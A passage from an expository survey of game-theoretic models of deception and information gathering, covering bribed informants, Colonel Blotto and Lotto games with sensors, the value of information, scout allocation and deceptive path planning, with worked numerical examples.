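At a price of 2 per informant, bribery was worthwhile only against a single informant. At 0.2, the trafficker could hold the value close to 3.4 against one informant and slow its rise against 5 or 15, but with 25 it still rose to 4. Against the large networks, he bribed while the informants were fairly inaccurate and stopped as they became more accurate. At 0.01, he kept the value very close to 3.4 even against many accurate informants, and the larger the network, the lower the accuracy at which he began to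 bribe.

### Jones's maxim

The "lemma" in the paper's title is a maxim from the literature on military deception, attributed to R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. According to the maxim, deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information. But, within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

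Jones described the contest in similar terms in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters. One side opens as many channels as it can, hoping the other will fail to block them all. The other side tries to send false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many of those channels as possible.

The model reproduces the first half well. Each extra informant raises the total cost of corrupting them, and past a certain number the trafficker stops deceiving. With perfect informants, he stops when there are more than 15 if each costs 0.2 to corrupt, and when there are more than 300 if each costs 0.01.

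Fuchs and Khargonekar think their results capture the maxim as a whole, because a trafficker who can bribe cheaply can compromise much of the network and make it unreliable. But a trafficker can make the network unreliable without getting the police to believe a lie. After a unanimous report from perfect informants, the police believe the drugs are at the centre with probability 0.8, just as they did before the report, whether the trafficker had to control one informant or 25. They raid the centre more often when the total price of bribery is higher, not when there are more channels. One informant priced at 2 produces more raids on the centre than 25 priced at 0.01.

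The second half of the maxim appears if the police don't know about the bribes. Suppose there are five informants, each right 75 percent of the time, and the police expect the drugs to be at the centre 80 percent of the time. If they take the reports at face value, their best policy is to raid whichever place the majority names. When the drugs are at the warehouse, the trafficker's chances of sending them to the centre are these:

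| Informants bribed to name the centre | Chance that the police raid the centre |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent |
| 1 | 26 percent |
| 2 | 58 percent |
| 3 or more | 100 percent |

Controlling more channels makes this deception more likely to succeed, up to a bare majority. The first half of the maxim therefore holds whether or not the observer suspects anything, but the second half, at least in this example, holds only if the observer suspects nothing.

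The first half has also met with scepticism. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer drew on experimental psychology to argue that people tend to fit conflicting information into what they already believe, and that this generally cancels the risk from leaks and channels outside the deceiver's control. The police in the model don't have this bias. If they did, a trafficker might be able to deceive them without corrupting several of the honest informants, provided they were already inclined to believe the lie.

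Jones recalled a case in which mistaken suspicion of a deception nearly did harm. By December 1943 the British had established that the German V-1 flying bomb existed and how it performed, and they asked the Americans for help against it. The American chiefs of staff wondered whether the Germans had planted the evidence to draw effort away from the Normandy landings. They agreed to help if someone they chose could inspect all the work behind the British assessment, and sent H. P. Robertson, a professor of applied mathematics at Princeton, who was convinced within an hour.

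The police in the model can't make an inspection like Robertson's, because they get a count of reports and can't ask how an informant came to know something. A bribed report looks exactly like an honest one in the model, whereas Jones advised intelligence services to make each channel more sophisticated, as well as to add channels, so that a false signal wouldn't match a genuine one.

The rule that all bribed informants must name the same place is another simplification. This doesn't matter when informants are perfect, because the trafficker wants unanimity. But if five honest informants are each right 75 percent of the time, all five will be right only 24 percent of the time, so five identical reports might look suspicious. A careful trafficker might want to pay four informants to name the centre and one to name the warehouse, which the rules forbid. The model also omits the risk that an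 informant takes the money and then tells the police, which would presumably grow with the number of people bribed.

### Colonel Blotto with sensors

A year later, in *A sequential Colonel Blotto game with a sensor network*, Fuchs and Khargonekar (2012) studied how to divide forces across several battlefields where the opponent has warning sensors that nobody can corrupt.

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players split limited forces among a number of battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Allocation in Strategic Adversarial Interactions*, trace the game to Émile Borel in 1921. Gross and Wagner solved it for two battlefields in 1950, but RobersonEstablished methods for the general case only in 2006. A player with a predictable split can usually be beaten. With six units each and three battlefields, 3-3-0 beats 2-2-2,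 0-4-2 beats 3-3-0, and 1-2-3 beats 0-4-2. Good play therefore requires mixed strategies, often complicated ones.

In the 2012 version, as Palafox and colleagues describe it, one player allocates forces across the battlefields. A sensor on each battlefield then reports whether the force there is above a fixed threshold, and the second player allocates after seeing the reports. The sensors are deterministic, so they never make mistakes, and both players know how they work.

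"Sequential" here means only that one player commits before the other. Each player still moves once, and the second sees a coarse summary of the first move instead of the move itself. *Sequential, nonzero-sum Blotto* deals with a defender who distributes resources before an attacker sees the allocation and chooses where to strike, and finds that the defender always plays the same simple strategy, without randomising. In the sensor-network games, the sensors report only "above" or "below", so the first player still has information to hide.

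The reports are also more informative together than separately. Suppose the first player has 30 units to divide among three battlefields, each with a threshold of 12. If the third sensor doesn't go off, that alone shows only that its battlefield has at most 12 units. But if the other two sensors go off, their battlefields must have more than 24 units between them, so the third has fewer than 6.

Fuchs and Khargonekar treat each battlefield as an all-pay auction, in which the higher bid wins but both bidders pay. Forces sent to a battlefield are like such bids because the loser can't use them elsewhere. A silent sensor puts an upper bound on the first player's bid, and an alarm puts a lower bound on it. From these bounded auctions, they derive conditions on how each player randomises on each battlefield taken separately. Any equilibrium must satisfy these conditions, which narrows the search,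 but strategies that satisfy them may not form an equilibrium.

### How the first player adapts to a threshold

In a later paper, *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2024) completely solve a simpler version with one battlefield and one threshold sensor. In a General Lotto game, a player's force may vary from draw to draw as long as its average stays within the budget. The second player wins ties and has the same average budget after either sensor report.

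In their example, the first player has an average force of 7 and the second has 10. Without a sensor, the second player wins 65 percent of the time. The first player sends nothing in 30 percent of contests and otherwise picks a force at random between 0 and 20. A sensor with a threshold of 13 raises the second player's chance of winning to about 73.5 percent.

In the same model, the first player's best strategy with that sensor in place is never to send a force between 0 and 13 units. It sends nothing 57 percent of the time, just over 13 units 21 percent of the time, and a random amount between 13 and about 26 units 22 percent of the time. Small forces are wasted because, when the sensor is silent, the second player knows that 13 units are enough to win and has nearly that many on average. The second player can now infer from silence that the battlefield is empty, but this doesn't hurt the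 first player, since a player who sends no force loses anyway. After an alarm, the second player can't tell 13 units from 26. The first player thus makes the reports less useful through its choice of forces, even though it can't falsify them.

If the scout sometimes learns the exact size of the force, the first player has no threshold to exploit. *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf, 2024) analyses this case, prompted by a problem from the Dutch defence ministry about drones spotting troops on the move. With the same average forces of 7 and 10, a scout who succeeds 30 percent of the time raises the second player's chance of winning to about 78 percent. The first player sends nothing somewhat more often and spreads its other forces over a wider range, with no gap. If the second player is weaker, but the ratio of its strength to the opponent's is at least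 the scout's chance of success, the first player does best to act as if there were no scout. In that range, raising the scout's chance of success by ten percentage points helps the second player as much as adding force equal to a tenth of the opponent's.

How much a threshold sensor helps the second player depends heavily on its threshold. At zero, the sensor shows only whether the first player has sent anything, and the second player's chance of winning stays at 65 percent. That chance peaks at just under 74 percent with a threshold of about 13.3, and falls back to 65 percent once the threshold reaches 20. Díaz-García and colleagues found that the information never hurts the second player, so that player would gain by choosing the threshold well. Fuchs and Khargonekar take the sensors as given, and Palafox and colleagues point out that the second player in these games does not decide where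 to place the sensors or how to tune them.

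## Buying information about an opponent: yes-or-no and smooth models

In other models, the uninformed side chooses how much to find out. *Modeling costly learning and counter-learning in a defender-attacker game* (Xu and Zhuang, 2016) studies an attacker who can spend resources to inspect a target before deciding whether to strike it. Palafox and colleagues study a defender who divides scouts among several directions of attack. In both models, the side being investigated knows about it and can react.

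### Paying to inspect a target

Xu and Zhuang designed their game with terrorism in mind. Terrorists often study a target for a long time before attacking, but earlier models had left out either the study or its cost. In the game, chance determines whether the target is vulnerable. For a fee, the attacker can find out whether the target looks vulnerable, though its appearance may be misleading. The defender can spend effort on counter-learning, which affects how the target looks and what an inspection costs, and on ordinary defence, which affects what a strike on a vulnerable target is worth.

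The attacker can strike at once, stay away, or inspect the target first. After an inspection, it can strike whatever the result, not strike at all, strike only if the target looks vulnerable, or strike only if it looks invulnerable. That makes six strategies. Inspecting and then ignoring the result wastes money, which rules out two of them.

Let G be the expected gain from striking a vulnerable target, W the loss from striking an invulnerable one, and C the cost of an inspection. The other four strategies have these expected payoffs:

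- Strike at once: P(vulnerable) × G − P(invulnerable) × W
- Inspect, and strike if the target looks vulnerable: P(vulnerable and looks it) × G − P(invulnerable but looks vulnerable) × W − C
- Inspect, and strike if the target looks invulnerable: P(vulnerable but looks invulnerable) × G − P(invulnerable and looks it) × W − C
- Stay away: 0

Learning is worthwhile if one of the two inspection strategies beats both striking at once and staying away. Xu and Zhuang found that any of these four strategies can occur in equilibrium, including the odd strategy of striking only targets that look invulnerable. This last strategy is most likely to appear when invulnerable targets very often look vulnerable.

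Suppose that half of all targets are vulnerable, G is 10, W is 12 and an inspection costs 1. Striking at once then loses 1 on average, so an attacker who can't inspect stays away. Suppose also that a vulnerable target looks vulnerable 70 percent of the time. The attacker's best plan depends on how often the defender makes an invulnerable target look vulnerable:

| Invulnerable target looks vulnerable | Strike if it looks vulnerable, before the fee | Strike if it looks invulnerable, before the fee | Best plan, after the fee |
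|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.9 | −3.9 | Inspect, strike if it looks vulnerable: 1.9 |
| 40 percent | 1.1 | −2.1 | Inspect, strike if it looks vulnerable: 0.1 |
| 70 percent | −0.7 | −0.3 | Stay away: 0 |
| 100 percent | −2.5 | 1.5 | Inspect, strike if it looks invulnerable: 0.5 |

In the last row, every invulnerable target looks vulnerable, so a target that looks invulnerable must be vulnerable. As in the attacker-defender game of 2000, a defender who deceives too much gives the attacker useful information again, but only if the attacker knows the rate. An attacker who still believed the rate was 10 percent, as in the first row, would strike whatever looked vulnerable and lose 3.5 on average.

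The fee makes the defender's task easier because an inspection has to be worth more than it costs. If inspections were free, the defender would need a rate between about 58 and 75 percent to keep the attacker away. With a fee of 1, any rate between about 42 and 92 percent works.

Counter-learning can also backfire on a defender who cares mainly about protecting vulnerable targets. If W is only 8, striking without inspecting earns the attacker 1 on average. At the 10 percent rate, the attacker still prefers to inspect, and in every 100 contests it hits 35 of the 50 vulnerable targets, because the other 15 happen to look invulnerable. If the defender raises the rate to 70 percent, inspections are no longer worth the fee, so the attacker strikes every target, including all 50 vulnerable ones.

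### When information hurts the player who has it

The value of information is the most that a decision-maker would pay to have it before deciding. Palafox and colleagues take this definition from Ronald Howard's 1966 *Information Value Theory*. In the first row of the table, an inspection is worth 2.9, and a perfect one would be worth 5.

Information can never have negative value for someone deciding alone, since they can ignore it. In 1953, David Blackwell proved the stronger result that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a "garbling" of the first, meaning that one could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first.

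An opponent changes this, because they may act differently if they learn that a player is informed. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, give a card game as an example. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then Player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Player 2 names the colour that Player 1 didn't, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, they both name the true colour and each get $2.

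Now suppose only Player 1 has seen the card. If Player 2 doesn't know this, Player 2 still names the other colour, and Player 1 gets $6 every time. If Player 2 does know, Player 2 copies the guess and both get $2. Player 1 therefore gains $3 by seeing the card if Player 2 doesn't know about it, and loses $1 if Player 2 does. Player 1 could promise to guess at random, but if Player 2 believed the promise, Player 1 would gain by breaking it.

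The harm disappears if matching guesses pay $3 each. The payments then always add up to $6, so the game is in effect zero-sum. A Player 1 who has seen the card can name its colour and get $3 if Player 2 copies the guess or $6 if Player 2 doesn't. Both amounts are at least the $3 that Player 1 expects without looking.

The same holds in zero-sum games generally, because a player with extra information can still use the strategy that guarantees the value of the game. In the original card game, Player 1's $3 was not guaranteed, because it depended on Player 2 choosing to disagree.

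Marcin Pęski extended Blackwell's theorem to zero-sum games in 2008. When the players' signals are independent given the hidden fact, one information structure is at least as good for a player as another in every zero-sum game if and only if it gives the player a signal that is at least as informative, in Blackwell's sense, and gives the opponent one that is at most as informative. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended the result to continuous signals and actions.

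A well-known economic example of harmful information involves two competing firms. Suppose the price of a good is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm moves first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower's best reply is to produce 3 and earn 9. Seeing the leader's choice therefore lowers the follower's profit by 7. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) explains that the follower can't credibly ignore what it has seen. Once the leader has produced 6, producing 4 instead of 3 would reduce the follower's profit from 9 to 8.

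Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected to comparisons like these because they involve the equilibria of two different games. In the second game, the player knows more, but the opponent also knows that the player knows more. Neyman placed both situations inside one larger game and proved that a player who alone receives better information is never worse off in that game. In the card game, suppose Player 1 sees the card with some probability, and Player 2 knows only that probability. If it is below one third, Player 2 still disagrees with every guess, so Player 1 expects $6 after seeing the card and $3 otherwise. If it is above one third, Player 2 always copies, and Player 1 gets $2 in both cases.

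In some games, information also helps every player. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of these games, in which the same outcome is the best available for every player.

### Dividing scouts among directions

In the smooth model of Palafox and colleagues, the "uncertain player" doesn't know the other player's costs, and the "certain player" knows everything. The certain player's type is one of m possible "worlds". In their main example, the uncertain player is a defender, the certain player is an attacker, and the world is the attacker's preferred direction of attack. The learner here is the defender, whereas in Xu and Zhuang's game it was the attacker.

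In Stage 1, the uncertain player divides its information-gathering resources among the worlds. The allocation r is a list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, where r_i is the probability of detecting world i if it is the true world. If there are three directions and all the scouts watch direction 1, then r = (1, 0, 0). In Stage 2, the uncertain player receives a signal, which is either the name of a world or silence, and then both players move.

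The model makes two assumptions about the signal:

1. There are no false positives. A signal that names a world is always right, although the scouts may miss the true one.
2. The certain player is fully aware. It knows the allocation and also the signal that the uncertain player received.

Palafox and colleagues call the second assumption a worst case, which is right for zero-sum games. In those games, a player is better off when the opponent's information gets worse, as *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) notes, citing Pęski. But the framework of Palafox and colleagues also covers games that aren't zero-sum, where an opponent's awareness can help the player. In the output example, the leading firm gains because the follower sees its choice.

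Silence is informative too. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of world i after silence is proportional to its prior probability times 1 − r_i. With three equally likely directions, this works out at (1 − r_i)/2:

- If r = (1, 0, 0), silence rules out direction 1, and the posterior is (0, 1/2, 1/2).
- If r = (1/2, 1/2, 0), the posterior is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), so silence points towards the direction that nobody is watching.
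- If r = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the posterior is the same as the prior, and silence reveals nothing.

The overall chance of a detection is one in three in each case, because the prior is uniform and the r_i add up to 1. The allocations differ only in which direction the scouts detect and in what the defender can infer when they detect nothing.

### The slope of an equilibrium

Palafox and colleagues use gradient descent to find a good allocation. They start from a guess for r, solve Stage 2, compute how a small change in r would affect the uncertain player's expected cost J, and take a small step in the direction that lowers J. If the step leads outside the permitted allocations, they move to the nearest permitted one. They repeat these steps until r settles.

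The difficult part is the slope of J. Changing r changes the probabilities of the signals, which affects J directly. It also changes how both players move after silence, and there is usually no explicit formula for those moves. (After a detection both players know the world, so the game they play no longer depends on r.)

An equilibrium does satisfy a set of equations, though. Each player has already made the best available move, so a tiny change in its own move makes no difference to its cost. Write z for all the moves after silence and F(z, r) = 0 for these equations. If r changes slightly, z must change by just enough to keep F at zero. The implicit function theorem gives the size of that change, and the slope of the cost is then

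dJ/dr = ∂J/∂r − (∂J/∂z)(∂F/∂z)⁻¹(∂F/∂r)

The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the effect through the players' moves. The published formula for the response of z is missing the minus sign.

Palafox and colleagues prove that the slope exists under these conditions:

- Every world gets some of the scouts, and nothing limits the players' moves in Stage 2.
- The cost functions are smooth enough to differentiate twice.
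- Each player's cost has definite curvature around its chosen move, so that the move responds to small changes in a definite way.
- The same is true of the uncertain player's cost once one allows for the certain player's reactions.

The tower-defence game in their experiment limits the moves, because each side has a fixed amount of force to divide. The slope is still well defined as long as each limit either clearly binds or clearly doesn't. In borderline cases, the algorithm uses a substitute called a subgradient.

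Palafox and colleagues knew of no earlier work in which a player shapes its own information continuously before a contest. Bertschinger and colleagues had already differentiated equilibrium payoffs with respect to the noise in an information channel to find what a small change in the channel would be worth to a player, but in their model players could not choose to make that change.

### The tower-defence experiment

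In a zero-sum game, an attacker can strike a tower from three directions, and each is equally likely to be the one it prefers. Each side divides one unit of force among the three directions. The attacker's force counts triple in its preferred direction and double in the others. In each direction where its multiplied force exceeds the defender's force, the attacker scores roughly the square of the difference.

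If the defender detects the preferred direction, it puts its entire defense there. The attacker still attacks there and scores (3 − 1)² = 4. Palafox and colleagues attribute this to the size of the bonus for the preferred direction, but the bonus is only just big enough, since attacking an undefended direction would also score 2² = 4.

They found that the defender's expected cost hardly depends on where the scouts go. Raising r_i increases the contribution to the cost from the case where the scouts detect world i and reduces the contribution from the case where they miss it, and these changes largely cancel. The best allocations send every scout in one direction.

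The costs can be worked out by hand because the attacker always does best in its preferred direction. The table also gives the mutual information between the signal and the attacker's preference, which is the expected reduction, in bits, in the defender's uncertainty about that preference.

| Scouts | Defence after silence | Mutual information | Defender's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One third in each direction | 0 | 7.11 |
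| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | One third in each direction | 0.53 | 6.07 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Everything in direction 3 | 0.58 | 5.67 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Half in direction 2, half in direction 3 | 0.92 | 5.50 |
| Perfect detection everywhere | Never needed | 1.58 | 4.00 |

Having scouts saves the defender at least 1.04, and placing them well saves at most another 0.57. Mutual information ranks the allocations correctly here, but it is a poor guide to how much their savings differ. Moving from equal thirds to an even split between two directions adds little information but saves 0.41. Then concentrating all the scouts in one direction adds much more information but saves only another 0.17.

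The two measures can rank sources differently. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that in almost any game, including zero-sum games, some small change to a channel gives a player less information but a higher payoff, provided that nothing restricts how the channel can change. This doesn't contradict Pęski's theorem, because the new channel need not be a garbling of the old one. It may carry less information overall but more of what the player needs. Palafox and colleagues avoid the problem in the smooth model by minimising the defender's cost directly.

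They describe the advice to concentrate the scouts as an interesting result of the experiment, but it follows from the assumptions in any zero-sum game of this kind. For any fixed plan for defending after silence, the expected loss is a straight-line function of r, because raising r_i only moves probability from the case where the scouts miss world i to the case where they detect it. For each allocation, the defender uses the plan with the lowest expected loss. The lowest of many straight lines forms an arch, and an arch is lowest at one of its ends, which here are the three allocations that put all the scouts in one direction. The defender could therefore compare those three instead of using gradient descent. If gradient descent started from equal thirds, symmetry would keep it there, at the allocation with the highest expected loss.

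Gradients become more useful if extra scouts in the same place bring diminishing returns. Suppose the probability of detecting an attack is the square root of the share of scouts watching its direction, so that half the scouts detect it 71 percent of the time. The defender still loses 5.50 with all the scouts in one direction, but now loses 4.98 with an even split between two directions and 5.31 with equal thirds.

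The experiment also provides little evidence about opponents who know they are being observed. The attacker knows where the scouts are and what they have reported, but it attacks in its preferred direction regardless, so the results would be the same if it lacked this knowledge.

In a variant, Palafox and colleagues raised the attacker's multiplier for direction 1 from 3 to 5 in the world where the attacker prefers that direction. The defender then guards direction 1 after silence even when an attack there is fairly unlikely. If the other two directions are equally likely, the defender sends everything to direction 1 once the probability of an attack there exceeds 27 percent, compared with 43 percent in the original game.

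### A smooth model of the deceiver

The word "smooth" comes from this paper, in which the learner shapes the information. The attacker knows about the scouts but cannot mislead them. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists the smooth paper among works on deception and contrasts it with its own work on learning about others. Three researchers worked on both papers. Xu and Zhuang's game is on the same list, where it fits better because its defender does use deception.

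In a smooth model of the deceiver, the informed player would choose how much to distort the signal. It might lower the scouts' chance of detecting it by a fraction h or, if the first assumption is dropped, cause false alarms at some rate. It would choose h to maximise its payoff in the resulting equilibrium minus the cost of the distortion, and the same slope formula would apply with h in place of r.

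Pan and colleagues explain why the target should be the equilibrium payoff and not a separate score for how misled the observer is. A player who maximises such a score may mislead its opponent even when this brings no advantage, which they call "deception for the sake of deception". They use "purposeful deception" only for manipulation of the opponent's beliefs that improves the deceiver's result.

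The tower game can be extended in this way. Suppose that hiding costs the attacker 5h², so that a little is cheap and a lot is expensive, and that the attacker sees where the scouts are before choosing h. If they are all in its preferred direction, it scores 4 when they detect it and 9 when they don't, because the defender then leaves that direction empty. Hiding is therefore worth 5h, and the best choice is h = 1/2. If the scouts are less concentrated, the attacker has less to gain and hides less:

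| Scouts | How much a scouted attacker hides (h) | Defender's expected cost without hiding | Defender's expected cost with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 5.50 | 6.33 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.25 | 5.67 | 6.08 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.10 | 6.07 | 6.18 |

Concentrating the scouts is now the worst of the three options. The argument for it no longer applies, because the attacker's hiding depends on how the scouts are allocated, and the attacker's loss from hiding is not a gain for the defender.

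In all three rows, the defender's best response to silence is the same whether or not it knows about the hiding. That knowledge helps earlier, when the defender places its scouts. A defender that doesn't know the attacker can hide puts all the scouts in one direction, expecting a cost of 5.50, but its actual cost is 6.33. A defender that knows the attacker's cost of hiding can split the scouts between two directions and reduce its own cost to 6.08.

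## Hiding a destination while moving towards it

A drug trafficker can bribe an informant without losing time, but the driver of a van carrying cash to one of several banks can't mislead a follower that way, because the follower learns from the route itself. The driver has to go somewhere the van would not otherwise go, which takes extra time. Researchers call choosing such a route deceptive path planning.

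Take a small road map with two possible destinations, A and B:

| Road | Length |
|---|---|
| Start to fork | 2 km |
| Fork to A | 3 km |
| Fork to bridge | 2 km |
| Bridge to A | 2 km |
| Bridge to B | 1 km |

Both destinations are 5 km from the start. A driver bound for B crosses the bridge. A driver bound for A normally turns off at the fork, but can cross the bridge instead, which adds a kilometre. Suppose 60 percent of drivers are bound for A.

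### Planning against a fixed rule

Early work treated the problem as one-sided, with the observer inferring the destination by a fixed rule that the mover knows and optimises against. *Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) studied robots that conceal their goals in this way. Later papers usually distinguish exaggeration, which means heading for a false goal, from ambiguity, which keeps several goals plausible for as long as possible. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardiña, 2017) makes a similar distinction between "showing the false" and "hiding the real". It ranks routes by how late they reach the last deceptive point, which is the last point at which the real goal does not appear more likely than every other goal.

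A typical rule assumes that movers prefer short routes. For each goal, the observer works out how long a detour the mover would have made if it were going there, then multiplies the goal's prior probability by e^(−detour), so each kilometre of detour divides the weight by about 2.7. At the bridge, the detour is 1 km for a driver bound for A and zero for a driver bound for B. The weights are 0.6/2.7 = 0.22 for A and 0.4 for B, so the observer's belief in A drops from 0.6 to 0.36, and the wrong destination now looks more likely.

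One objection is that a real observer would change its rule. If every driver bound for A crossed the bridge, crossing it would reveal nothing, and the right belief there would be 0.6.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested this with an observer, a neural network that had learned to recognise goals from honest journeys. After each of 400 further journeys, the observer learned from the full route and the true goal. Planners with a fixed style of deception were effective at first, but by the end the observer was identifying the true goal early in the journey. Cao and colleagues built a planner that anticipates how the observer will learn, and it remained much more effective. In a version where pirates chase the mover, though, even this planner was caught more often as the observer gained experience.

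Their observer learns the truth after every trip, which a real observer often would not. Still, the result shows how much the older methods depend on an observer who stays the same. Planners of the older kind continue to appear, such as *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), which handles several movers at once but assumes a passive observer who expects everyone to take an optimal path.

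### The Eater and the Mover

In *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023), the observer, called the Eater, acts as well as watches. Each of two goals on a grid holds a pile of bananas. The Mover knows which goal is the true one and walks towards it one square at a time. After each step, the Eater eats one banana from either pile or half a banana from each. The game ends when the Mover reaches the true goal, and the Mover wants as little as possible to have been eaten there.

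The Eater has no prior and forms no beliefs. It maximises what it will have eaten at the true goal in the worse of the two cases.

Rostobaya and colleagues call a step ambiguous if it changes the distance to both goals by the same amount, and explicit if it brings the Mover closer to one and takes it farther from the other. In the equilibrium they found, the Mover takes a shortest path and makes all its ambiguous moves first. The Eater responds to an explicit move by eating at the goal the Mover has approached. After an ambiguous move, the Eater adds the number of bananas already eaten at each goal to the Mover's remaining distance from that goal. It eats where this total is lower, or half from each pile if the totals are equal.

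Suppose the goals are four squares apart in a row, and the Mover starts four rows below the point midway between them. Each goal is six steps away, so an Eater who knew the true goal would eat six bananas there. In equilibrium, the Mover first walks four steps up, which reveals nothing about the true goal, and the Eater eats two bananas from each pile. The Mover then takes two steps sideways to the true goal, and the Eater eats two more bananas there, for a total of four.

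In an example of their own, the Mover also loses four bananas on the equilibrium route. It loses five on a route of the same length that makes the explicit moves first, and six if it feints towards the false goal. A feint never reduces the Mover's losses in this game, because the Mover has to undo each step towards the false goal with a step towards the true one. The Eater eats a banana on that return step, and the feint can save at most one banana elsewhere.

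This result depends on the Eater planning for the worst case, which means it ignores how likely each goal is, even if it knows. Rostobaya and colleagues also tried an Eater who splits its meal evenly after every ambiguous move. From one corner of their grid, this Eater eats 7 bananas instead of 6 if the second goal is the true one, but only 1.5 instead of 3 if the first is. The even split would do better on average for an Eater who gave the second goal a probability above 60 percent.

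### Hiding speed

A mover can also hide its abilities. Shishika and colleagues studied a differential game, in which the players move continuously. A turret at the centre of a circle turns at a limited speed and captures an attacker by pointing at it. Two attackers approach from different sides and try to reach the circle. The attackers are either both fast or both slow, and the turret knows the two possible top speeds but not which one is true.

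From some starting positions, the right first turn depends on the answer. The table gives the number of attackers that get through:

| Turret's choice | Attackers are slow | Attackers are fast |
|---|---|---|
| Turn one way and try to catch both | 0 | 2 |
| Turn the other way and make sure of one | 1 | 1 |

Fast attackers in this game may do better by moving below top speed, although top speed is almost always best in ordinary pursuit games. Shishika and colleagues call a strategy information-limiting if every type makes the same moves and those moves are possible for every type. In their main example, both types travel at the slow speed along the headings that would suit fast attackers. However long the turret watches, it learns nothing about their type. Meanwhile, the range of angles from which it can keep both options open shrinks to nothing, and it has to guess. If it tries to catch both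 attackers and they are fast, they speed up and both get through.

The attackers can't always force this dilemma. Sometimes the turret has time to reach an angle from which the same turn is right for both speeds, so the attackers gain nothing from their secret. Shishika and colleagues prove exactly when the turret can do this. In the example they plot, positions that lead to a dilemma are not rare.

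The turret in this model knows that the attackers may be holding back, but it still has to guess whether they are fast. The model has no prior, so it doesn't specify how the turret should guess. If the turret had a prior, it should try to stop both attackers at that point if it thinks they are more likely to be slow. Trying for both lets two through if they are fast and none if they are slow, while caution always lets one through. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) finds a similar benefit for a single evader that moves slowly until its pursuer has committed to a chase suited to a slow target, and then speeds up.

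### A Bayesian game on a road map

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, returned to hidden destinations with an observer who has beliefs and maximises its average result. An Attacker travels to one of two goals, and only it knows which. Each time the Attacker takes a road, the Defender sees which one and reinforces one of the goals. On the small map, let the Defender add one unit of defence for every kilometre of that road. It can't move the units later. The game is zero-sum, and the Attacker wants to find as few units as possible at its true goal.

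If the Defender knew the destination, it would put every unit there, and the Attacker would take the shortest route. On the small map, the Attacker would then face 5 units at either goal.

When the Defender doesn't know, its equilibrium rule looks only at progress towards the likelier goal, here A. Let c be the shortest distance from A that the Attacker has reached so far. Then

probability of reinforcing A = (c before the road − c after the road) / length of the road

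and otherwise the Defender reinforces B. On the small map the rule gives these probabilities:

| Road | Length | c before and after | Probability of reinforcing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to fork | 2 | 5, then 3 | 1 |
| Fork to A | 3 | 3, then 0 | 1 |
| Fork to bridge | 2 | 3, then 2 | 1/2 |
| Bridge to A | 2 | 2, then 0 | 1 |
| Bridge to B | 1 | 2, then 2 | 0 |

An Attacker bound for A faces an average of 2 + 3 = 5 units if it turns off at the fork, and 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 if it crosses the bridge. It could also drive to the bridge, return to the fork and take the direct road. That journey is 9 km long, but the return to the fork adds no new progress and the direct road adds only 2 km of new progress, so the total is again 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 5.

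The reason is that the length of the road cancels. The expected number of units added to A on any road is the length times the probability, which is just the new progress made on that road. By the time the Attacker arrives, its progress adds up to its initial distance from A, whatever route it took. (Going through B first can't bring the cost below 5 either.)

An Attacker bound for B does much better. The Defender adds no units to B while the Attacker travels to the fork, 1 on average while it travels to the bridge, and 1 while it travels the last road, for an average total of 2 instead of 5.

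### Why the Defender tosses a coin

The Defender's allocations don't affect where the Attacker goes next, so at each step the Defender should reinforce whichever goal it now thinks is more likely. Tossing a coin on the road to the bridge is therefore optimal only if the Defender assigns each goal a probability of exactly 0.5 at that point.

The Attacker can bring this about because it doesn't mind which route it takes when bound for A. It then crosses the bridge two thirds of the time and turns off at the fork otherwise. Out of 100 Attackers, 60 are bound for A and 40 of those cross the bridge, along with all 40 who are bound for B. A Defender who knows this assigns a probability of 0.5 to each destination when it sees the Attacker take the road to the bridge. In general, the fraction of Attackers bound for A that cross the bridge is the prior probability of B divided by that of A.

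If the Defender knows the Attacker's habits and responds as well as it can, other ways of mixing the routes are worse for the Attacker:

| How often A-bound Attackers cross the bridge | Belief in A on the road to the bridge | Goal the Defender reinforces there | Average units at the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | B | 4.2 |
| Two thirds of the time | 0.5 | Either | 3.8 |
| Always | 0.6 | A | 4.0 |

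The Defender also needs the coin toss. If it always reinforced A on that road, an Attacker bound for A would face 6 units by crossing the bridge, so it would stop crossing. Anyone on the road would then be heading for B. But if the Defender always reinforced B there, an A-bound Attacker would face only 4 units and would always cross, and the Defender should then have reinforced A.

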